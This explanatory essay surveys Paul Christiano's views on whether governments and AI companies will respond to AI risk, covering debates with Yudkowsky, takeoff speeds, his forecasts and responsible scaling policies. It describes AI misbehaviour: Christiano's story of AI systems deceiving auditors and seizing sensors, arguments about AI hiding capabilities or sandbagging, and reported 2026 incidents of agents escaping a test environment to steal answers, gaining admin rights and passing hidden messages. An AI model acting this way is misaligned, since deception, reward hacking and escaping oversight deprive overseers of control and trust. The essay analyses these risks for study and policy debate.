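# Paul Christiano on how governments and AI companies will respond to AI risk

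## What Christiano expects of governments and companies

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model using people's judgements of its answers. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and the board's safety and security committee.

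Christiano worries most about an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control that humans can no longer take back. How likely this is depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and partly on whether companies hold back models they cannot vouch for and whether governments notice the danger in time and make them do so. He has long expected governments and companies to respond, often late and badly, but enough to affect the risk. He has since become much more alarmed, and by November 2026 he wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms for the time being, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

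An early version of the position appears in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He called the number made up, and placed it below the estimates of the most pessimistic researchers and above those of almost everyone else. He was less gloomy than his colleagues because he counted several "saving throws", or chances to escape harm. The technical problem might turn out not to be serious, researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or developers might cope by trying things as they went. If all of that failed, people might look at what they were about to build and decide not to build it.

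Only the last of these hopes depends on institutions. Christiano argued that people do not want to build an AI that destroys what they value, so more of them can act as the evidence that a given AI would do so becomes clearer. He also admitted that he knew little about the institutions, and said that seeing how they dealt with comparable problems could change his mind.

### Yudkowsky's case for expecting failure

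Christiano gave his fullest statement on the subject in June 2022, in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Years later, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* recalled the two men as the field's main thought leaders, with Yudkowsky speaking for the pessimists and Christiano for people who saw a reasonable chance of aligning AI built along existing lines.

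*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans, would probably kill everyone. Most are technical, but a few deal with what society could do about it, and these take competition as their starting point.

If the leading company decides not to build a dangerous system, weaker and weaker actors will still come within reach of the same capability, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. Building only weak, safe systems has the same problem,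 since somebody else will build the strong one. His recurring example was Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world six months after everyone else had behaved well. He accused the laboratory's leaders of openly disdaining talk of AGI safety.

Yudkowsky concluded that the first people with a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He said he did not advocate this and meant it as a mild overestimate of the power required. The real candidates were outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without scandal, and he expected them to stay there. He also denied that any gentle pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak to stop other developers. For example, using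 GPT-4 to improve public debate would not stop Facebook's lab from continuing its work.

Little of this concerns governments. Yudkowsky's low opinion of them shows mainly in what he thinks nobody will do, such as halt progress worldwide, and in his description of a civilisation that might survive, none of which he saw around him. Such a civilisation would have had a written plan decades ago, half the people entering string theory would have gone into alignment instead, and those in charge would be looking for flaws in their own proposals.

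This is hard to dispute as a report on how little anyone had prepared by 2022, but it is weaker evidence about how institutions would behave once they faced dangerous AI. On that question, Yudkowsky relies on a different premise, that AI could go from human-level ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to react.

### What Christiano concedes

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, and warned that he was mostly stating the disagreements without argument. The points of agreement about institutions are pessimistic.

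Christiano wrote that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon, and that there will probably be no strong consensus about this until such systems pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. There may never be a "fire alarm". Social and political pressure pulls the discussion towards how AI shifts power between existing groups. Even people who think about accidents tend to prefer scenarios that sound realistic and less like science fiction, and these are much less likely to end in permanent disaster. He thought it very possible that this would not change until after AI systems capable of such a disaster exist.

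Christiano saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the danger. He called it wishful thinking to respond to a story of catastrophe by saying that we would never let it happen. He considered a simple ban on building powerful AI a difficult policy because it requires rival states to cooperate, and such cooperation has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

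In 2019 Christiano was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes. The COVID pandemic lowered his confidence further. It was arguably the kind of test he had described to AI Impacts, a chance to see how institutions handle a problem somewhat like AI risk. He gave no new figure and did not say which failures had influenced him, so the size of the change is unknown. One pandemic is also a small sample. Still, the change puts him below even odds on the most general form of the question, although people describe him as the optimist.

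Christiano also described a difficulty specific to AI, which is that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. He thought researchers could still learn a great deal from experiments, but companies can push ahead without those lessons, and in his view that makes the institutional problem vastly harder.

### The dispute over a pivotal act

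With so much conceded, what is left to disagree about? Mainly what has to be done, and who could do it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period in several undramatic ways, none of which has to save the world alone. They can speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is a risk, which matters a good deal if consensus is lacking. They can also use up what he called "free energy", roughly the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise seize to grow explosively. He added that the search for one decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should be doing.

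His second objection was that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would require a laboratory to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power over everyone else, and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A laboratory with that much power could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how strongly and effectively governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is. The plan also requires someone to build extremely powerful AI first, which Yudkowsky himself thinks will very probably kill everyone.

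The alternative is to persuade governments to restrict powerful computers through ordinary policy influence. Christiano granted that this would be an unusual success by historical standards. He thought that ruling it out in favour of a laboratory's seizure of power required extreme confidence about the details of policy. He allowed that someone who knew far more about government than he did might be entitled to that confidence, but Yudkowsky did not seem to be that person.

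Christiano said the policy route's chances of working were much higher than the overall probability Yudkowsky gives to survival, but he did not say it would probably work. Yudkowsky thinks survival is very unlikely, so even a policy with a one in ten chance of working could fit Christiano's claim.

Christiano's remark that governments would respond strongly is about a company that tries to acquire overwhelming power. States have long experience in dealing with rivals of that sort, but a company that obeys the law while training a model with hidden goals would not provoke them in the same way. The remark does not imply that governments would act as firmly against misalignment as against an attempted coup, and Christiano's own concessions suggest that they would not.

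These arguments only partly answer Yudkowsky's point about the deadline. If another developer is going to build an unaligned AGI in six months, good research and persuasive demonstrations will not stop it by themselves. Christiano needs enough time for modest contributions to add up, and he needs the evidence to persuade governments to restrain later developers, which is the same bet on policy as before. The time available depends on how fast AI progresses, and he expects weaker systems to change the world visibly before overwhelming ones exist.

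Christiano was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's complaint about the missing plan. He did not believe that worlds where humanity survives have the sort of plan Yudkowsky was looking for, and he doubted that Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice. But he agreed that no existing alignment plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision, and that a clearer plan would help if the problem proved severe and arrived quickly.

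### A competent world that still loses control

In 2021, Christiano used a short story to make the point that even a vigorous response to AI risk can fail to prevent a catastrophe. He deliberately set the story in a society that handles AI more competently than he expects, and made alignment somewhat harder than he expects.

In the story, AI systems come to run factories, shipping, investment and weapons design. Humans soon lose the ability to judge the designs, so they judge results, such as whether a fund pays out or whether cities are safe at the end of a war game. In one failure, an AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, which regulators eventually shut down. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them. In a military exercise, drones corrupt communications so that all appears well while they let the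 enemy take a city. After each failure, developers change the training so that a deception discovered later counts heavily against the system, and they add more cameras and auditors to monitor the existing ones. When untraceable drones threaten to make theft and kidnapping easy, governments sign treaties and introduce rules that let them trace an attack to whoever is responsible, and the rules work by every measure that people can understand.

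In Christiano's account, governments find it hard to shut down their automated economies. A country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and governments strongly prefer safety rules that don't make them less competitive. Oversight gradually passes to AI systems whose only real aim is to prevent reports of trouble. Watchdogs keep issuing warnings, but nobody can tell which are true. Finally, the AI systems take control of the sensors and data centres, keep the reports favourable, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

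Regulators in this story correct every failure they can see. Each correction trains the AI systems to avoid visible trouble, and eventually the systems can cause harm without any visible trouble. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He doubted that society would be so unified, and he expected people in reality to have more time than his characters and to make more progress on alignment. The story illustrates how institutions could respond to every incident and still lose control, but it is not evidence of how likely that is.

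In Christiano's usual picture of failure, humans make much less effort. He told Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, that they would probably not push back very hard and that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but finds that somehow nothing ever happens and there is nobody to hold accountable. By then, humans would find it hard to take the work back from AI. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, no one can easily opt out alone. AI systems could also simply stop humans from taking the work back if, as in his example, they outnumbered humans ten to one.

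This describes the cases in which humanity fails, partly because its response is feeble. But Christiano did not think resistance would be enough either. If people badly botched alignment and then fought back, he expected something more like an outbreak of violent conflict.

### How much rests on institutions

In the same interview with Filan, Christiano put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10% or 20% of humanity's potential, after accounting for the chance that alignment succeeds. That is a low figure for someone who would soon put humanity's chance of rising to the challenge below one half. He could hold both opinions because much of his hope didn't depend on humanity rising to the challenge. In 2019 he gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance, and put the odds that there was a serious problem at all at only about two to one.

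Institutions improve those chances, even if they can't solve the problem alone. Christiano told AI Impacts that his saving throws were correlated, since an incompetent society is more likely both to leave the problem unsolved and to fail to coordinate. But strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Partial theoretical understanding, some competent improvisation and some willingness to hold back might be enough together, even if none would be enough alone. On this view, even a mediocre response from governments helps, provided the technical problem is not too hard.

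Christiano still held this combination of views after he became more alarmed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take domestic and international coordination. He also wrote that frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, had a lot of power to improve the situation on their own. He claims that governments and companies are likely enough to respond that their response changes the odds of a takeover, but he leaves open whether it will be adequate.

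## How gradual progress is supposed to give time and evidence

Christiano thinks governments and companies may notice the danger from AI in time to respond, because he expects AI to improve gradually. On this view, people will use weaker systems before overwhelmingly powerful ones exist, so the world will see what AI can do and some of the ways it goes wrong. Researchers will learn from the failures while everyone can still survive them. Politicians and executives will then have a reason to act, and perhaps a few years to do so. Any of these steps could fail, and Christiano himself has pointed out several weak ones.

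### The 2018 definition

People who study AI risk use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise the claim would be almost empty, since in a growing economy output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

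At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside anything in modern economic history. Christiano imagined AI that could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year, followed some years later by AI that could produce 100%. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between.

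Even a slow takeoff might give little notice. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI does the same work as humans and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as humans do. Four years earlier, AI produces 1/81 as much. If human output stays flat, total output grows by about 2% in the first of those four years, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth. With a little ordinary growth in human output, total output doubles over the four years, which satisfies Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. But a finance ministry watching the figures would see nothing very strange for the first two years.

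Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff would make AI's importance obvious well before AI could kill everyone, and would give people time to experiment and policymakers time to understand. But he added that it would all happen within a few years, and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

### The debate with Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson argued years earlier that AI progress would be gradual, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the heir to that side of the argument. Christiano's main point is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would already change the world almost as much.

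Human evolution is a counterexample to the view that AI progress will be gradual. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours, yet they have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more steadily.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line and then debated it with Christiano in an online chat. He accepted that every powerful AI will have a precursor, but doubted that the precursor would be much use. He pointed out that there was a nearly critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. He also argued that behaviour can change abruptly when ability changes smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave, because its operators would catch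 it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. If he is right, the failures that researchers were hoping to learn from may never appear.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation and bureaucracy to stop weaker AI from having much effect on the economy. In his main scenario, output grows at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

Christiano was less sure of gradual progress than his role in the debate suggests. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky had in mind. Economic output is also only a rough guide to danger, because AI that is very good at research or hacking could become a threat before it has done much for economic growth. In that case, a slow takeoff in the economic sense might never happen.

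### What weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that humanity has to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when failure would be irreversible, but he thought people could learn something before then. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, and standards they could not yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI system. He thought they could even study in advance how an AI might behave well just to deceive its overseers.

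Christiano also argued that weaker systems should reveal their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that hold back. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who often imagines an AI that hides what it can do and waits. Christiano expected an AI to do something slightly less impressive before any AI could build molecular machines. By the time one could build them, AI would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

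Christiano expected AI to improve itself the way humans improve it, by doing research, and to get better at this gradually. It would be able to suggest ideas and spot problems with them well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who favours theory over experiment, disputed several of these claims in a review of the post. Kosoy argued that an AI trained on a subject with plenty of data might deliberately fail when used on a subject with little, and that its training would not prevent this. AI may also help alignment research less than it helps AI research in general, because success may be much easier to specify for general AI research.

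On self-improvement, Kosoy started from a growth model that Christiano had used, dx/dt = x², in which the rate of progress is the square of the level already reached. Its solution, x = 1/(T − t), rises smoothly to infinity at a finite date T. Kosoy suggested that there could be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and a steeper one for AI designed to improve itself. When the second overtakes the first, the rate of progress jumps, though the level of AI does not, and T suddenly gets much closer. Kosoy agreed that researchers would learn something from experiments, but worried that they would not learn enough in time unless development stopped.

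Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had measurements to settle whether gradual progress would give people enough time and evidence to respond to AI risk. But Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on points that strictly limit that hope. He thought most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable. He thought this would more likely take years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He also saw no strong technical barrier around human level that would hold AI up for a while.

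The other limit is that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so gradual progress gives them a chance to learn about alignment but does not force them to take it. Christiano wrote that humanity usually settles disputes about method by seeing what fails, and that with alignment it would have to rely to an unusual degree on careful reasoning.

### Would a warning change anything?

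Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in October 2022 that warning shots, meaning public incidents that reveal a danger before it does irreversible harm, probably wouldn't change much. He pointed out that people who worried about engineered pandemics wanted to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and didn't get a ban even after COVID. He saw little reason to expect better after an AI accident. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in 2021 about Christiano's prediction that everyone would already be "freaking out" before very powerful AI arrived. He said the world did freak out about COVID, in a sense, but regulators kept to their leisurely pace and nobody scrambled to build more vaccine factories.

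COVID is an imperfect comparison for an AI incident. Nobody established that laboratory research caused the pandemic, so it did not clearly show that such research is dangerous. After an AI incident, by contrast, the developer may have records of exactly what its system did. A warning can also change companies' behavior without any new law if it frightens the few that build the most capable models.

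Christiano's estimates also reflect his belief that even a mediocre response helps. In the discussion of his 2023 post "My views on 'doom'", a commenter put the chance of disaster above 95% if governance failed. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, and at 15% given the efforts he expected. He found it hard to separate regulation from what companies do voluntarily, and doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that ordinary, imperfect efforts remove more than two-thirds of the risk. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder would expect the same efforts to achieve far less.

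### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79*, records of the agents' reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test and carried on anyway. Another newsletter, *AI Radar #35*, called the attack "the first warning shot". After the attack, Anthropic checked its own models and found that several had earlier broken into companies from supposedly sealed environments. Meta found the same.

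OpenAI had already received a smaller warning. Its agents had been leaving each other messages unnoticed since May, and on July 4 they caused an outage that revealed they had gained administrator rights on the company's systems. OpenAI took the rights away, patched the system and went on training. Within days the agents had found another way to exchange messages, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. This is uncomfortably close to Christiano's story about a society that fixes each visible failure and then carries on.

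The companies reacted more strongly to the second incident. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that OpenAI slowed its frontier development. OpenAI also increased its monitoring of internal agents, restricted internal use of a new model called Astra and delayed the model's release. Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training, according to Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* judged the alliance to be mostly a lobbying effort for open-source models.

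In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Many other members, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for more information, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the companies to pause AI development.

That is more than Soares's argument would lead one to expect, particularly from the companies. But letters and bills do not restrain anybody until they lead to rules, and companies that chose to slow down can speed up again. Much of the reaction also treated the attack as a cybersecurity problem. Michael Dalton, who presented some of OpenAI's findings at a security conference, warned that criminals would soon use groups of agents deliberately and called for faster work on defence. He may well be right about criminals, but better defences against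 them do not explain why OpenAI's own agents did something that nobody at OpenAI wanted. Christiano had predicted in 2022 that people's attention would drift towards the more familiar kind of danger.

Christiano took the incidents as evidence about alignment. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he would learn a lot from seeing whether AI systems behave nicely in order to betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face was cruder than that kind of betrayal, but it fits a concern he described in September 2026, that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggests this is not just a theoretical possibility.

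### Christiano's forecasts

For years, Christiano has given numerical estimates of what he expects. People tend to quote these estimates side by side, though most refer to different events.

| Date | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Expected value of the future lost through failure to align AI | None given | None | About 10% |
| 2021 | Humanity's potential lost through failure to align AI | None given | None | 10% or 20% |
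| 2023, "My views on 'doom'" | AI takeover of any kind | None given | None | 22% |
| 2023, same post | Takeover by AI that humans build, included in the 22% | None given | None | 15% |
| 2023, discussion of the post | Takeover by AI that humans build | None given | No effort to avoid it | About 50% |
| 2023, same post | Most humans die, in a takeover or otherwise | Within 10 years of powerful AI | None | 20% |
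| 2023, same post | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | None | 46% |
| 2023, interview | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | By 2030; by 2040 | None | 15%; 40% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
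| November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |

In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel used a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's energy, as the test for extremely advanced AI. Christiano said his answers were six to nine months old and that all such numbers were "pretty made up". In "My views on 'doom'", he advised readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

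Christiano's figures of 10% in 2019, 22% in 2023 and 15% in September 2026 do not form a trend, because the first is a loss of value, the second is the chance of a takeover at any time, and the third covers only three years. In 2023 he thought extremely advanced AI was unlikely before 2030, so most of the takeover risk he saw then must have been further off. By 2026 he thought a substantial risk was close. The newer figures don't show whether he also thinks the total risk has grown.

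The two figures for the next year, from September and November 2026, refer to more or less the same event. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, recorded the second as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The earlier figure of 4% also fits that description, because it is slightly closer to 10% than to 1% on a logarithmic scale, the natural one for comparing small risks. Christiano may have become more worried in those two months, but the numbers alone do not prove it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also paraphrases Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

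### When AI does the research

Christiano now talks about months mainly because AI may soon take over AI research. In his September statement, he cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. His own guess was several months to several years.

Once AI does all the research, a better training method immediately produces more and better AI researchers, which can look for the next improvement. But new ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computing power, which does not grow as quickly. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought the feedback from better researchers might be strong enough to overcome these limits. That would cause an intelligence explosion, with more algorithmic progress in six months than in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed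 this would lead to superintelligent AI.

Other forecasters disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of one before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

The argument is consistent with Christiano's view that AI improves by steps, because the steps could still come too quickly for anyone outside the company to react. If almost ten years of progress fit into six months, each month would contain about a year and a half of progress. OpenAI published its two technical reports on the Hugging Face attack more than a month after it happened. During an intelligence explosion, the models in such a report would be long out of date before anyone read it.

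The evidence would also be harder to see, because AI that works mainly on improving AI can advance a long way inside a data centre before it much affects the wider economy. If superintelligence arrived within a year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast by the 2018 definition, because world output has not come close to doubling in the past four years.

In November, Christiano told Patel that developers probably don't have mature enough risk assessment and governance to notice when things start to go badly wrong, or to respond properly. In another part of the interview, which Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano called it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

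## Company commitments to stop at stated danger signs

Evidence of danger does little good if companies can ignore it. In 2023 Christiano promoted a remedy, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a developer publishes which capabilities require which protective measures, and when it would stop until those measures are ready. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published by METR that September, gives the basic description. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and was then called ARC Evals and part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR credited him with much of the idea's content and design, so he was partly defending his own work when he defended such policies a month later.

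### How a policy is supposed to work

A developer decides which capabilities it could not handle safely with its current security and safeguards. It tests its models regularly, early enough to catch those capabilities as they emerge. If a model reaches one of them, the developer must add the matching protections, and if it can't do that quickly, it stops making its models more capable until it can. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer was keeping its commitments.

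If a model can guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, its developer needs safeguards that keep users from getting this help, and security good enough that nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. The developer must not deploy the model without the safeguards, even to its own staff, or develop more models with the same ability without the security. For AI that could cause human extinction or automate AI research, METR thought a developer might have to pause indefinitely, because adequate protection could require advances in basic science.

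METR allowed one exception, because the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop and careless ones rush ahead. A developer that had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might continue in some circumstances. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind the same month. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own protective measures. In it, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

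Christiano liked how specific Anthropic's policy was. Anthropic named the test results that would move it to the third level, ASL-3. He thought there was a well over 90% chance that this trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe. For that level, Anthropic aimed for security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense. It also promised to publish a board-approved definition of the fourth level, with tests for it, before going beyond the third.

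Christiano also complained that the tests were "extremely rough and preliminary" and that nobody had worked out the audits and simulated attacks that would give outsiders confidence in Anthropic's security. He objected that the company's board could approve changes to the policy without independent oversight. He also saw a small but real risk even before ASL-3 and would have voted for a lower threshold.

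### Why Christiano supported them

In October 2023, when explaining how he thought these policies related to regulation, Christiano said he did not believe developers were ready for very powerful AI, because they lacked the scientific understanding to deploy it safely and the security even to train it safely. He thought pausing at once would be the safest course in an ideal world. But he considered the risk at the time low enough that a company or country could defend continuing if it had a good enough plan to detect and respond to rising risk.

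Christiano wrote that a durable worldwide pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk further, but was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure that pausing large training runs in the West alone would help. Chips would keep accumulating, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some training might move to countries with laxer rules.

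Christiano did not want companies' promises to replace the law. He thought that some developers would never make such promises, that nobody would supervise the promises properly, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He believed a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to make regulation easier by giving officials working practices to copy and by making it normal to say that development may have to stop. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had believed they made regulation harder.

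### Could a good policy cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He reasoned that people would probably see stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements could then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause.

A policy triggered by warnings cannot prevent a disaster that comes without one. Let *w* be the share of the risk that comes without warning, and *s* the share of the remaining risk that the policy prevents. The fraction of the original risk left over is

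*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*).

If 20% of the risk comes without warning, a policy that prevents all the rest cuts the total risk fivefold. If it prevents only 80% of the rest, 36% of the total remains, which is less than a threefold cut. For a tenfold cut, at most 10% of the risk can come without warning, and at 10% the policy must prevent all the rest. At 5%, it must still prevent about 95% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that Christiano was asking a lot of both the tests and the people who act on them.

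In his replies to commenters, Christiano said that almost all of the risk comes from people failing to manage dangers that have already appeared.

One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is and that the few extra years a policy might provide are unlikely to turn failure into success. In 2023 the commenter estimated that even a strong international treaty would only lower the risk of catastrophe from about 60% to 50%, but by March 2026 they no longer agreed with that forecast.

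Christiano replied that if alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good policy would require a much longer pause. If a huge industry were halted for years over safety, researchers could put perhaps a thousand times as much effort into the problem as in a careless world. If they still couldn't solve it, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years, long enough for other technologies or new institutions to change the situation.

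He also clarified that a "very good" policy meant one backed by international regulation, with export controls on countries that stayed out. That makes the tenfold estimate easier to believe, but the estimate is then largely about what governments could do and does not apply to voluntary promises by a few companies. It also leaves out dangers that tests of AI models wouldn't catch. Another commenter asked about the 15% chance Christiano had given to humanity ruining its future in some other way during rapid technological change, and he agreed that an RSP would not address it.

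### The dispute over pausing

Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Lawfare notes that no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. Defenders of RSPs thought companies might accept those instead.

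Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that an RSP was a better kind of pause because it stated in advance what would start and end it. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, thought that people who did not yet believe AI was dangerous could still agree to pause if certain things happened, and that this wider agreement would make it easier to pass good laws.

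Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, thought the framework was badly designed. Other dangerous industries begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then look systematically for ways things could go wrong and estimate how likely each is. Campos argued that RSPs skipped much of this and let companies promise more safety than they delivered. Other critics called the result safety-washing, meaning a company gets credit for caution while continuing much as before. One commenter on Christiano's post warned of regulatory capture if governments adopted a framework the companies had invented.

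Campos had a good point about acceptable risk, because nobody can tell whether a threshold is early enough without some idea of how often it may fail. Christiano had to supply such a figure himself when he assessed ASL-3. He also conceded part of the complaint about the name, writing that it was reasonable to object that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". But he thought concrete promises gave critics much more to attack than a mere promise to be careful.

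Some supporters of a pause worried instead that if the experts recommended only what seemed achievable, politicians might never learn that many of those experts considered a global pause the better policy.

### What became of Anthropic's promise

Other developers soon adopted similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had published frameworks or drafts by early 2025.

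The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes made to the policy after its adoption, which show what happened to the features Christiano had singled out.

| Christiano's comment in 2023 | The position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Praised the specific test results that would trigger ASL-3 | In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is far enough from a threshold |
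| Praised the rule that the board approve a definition of the next level in advance | Anthropic dropped the general promise to define tests for each next level in March 2025 |
| Praised the security goal for ASL-3 | In May 2025 Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the standard |
| Wanted better tests | Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details of future tests in advance |
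| Wanted outside audits | Outsiders check each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and must review its risk reports in some cases |
| Wanted independent oversight of changes | The board still approves changes, after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission |

Outside scrutiny improved while the specific promises became weaker. Some of the changes were reasonable, since a fixed test can quickly become useless when models improve every few months. The early slips were minor. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some of the tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

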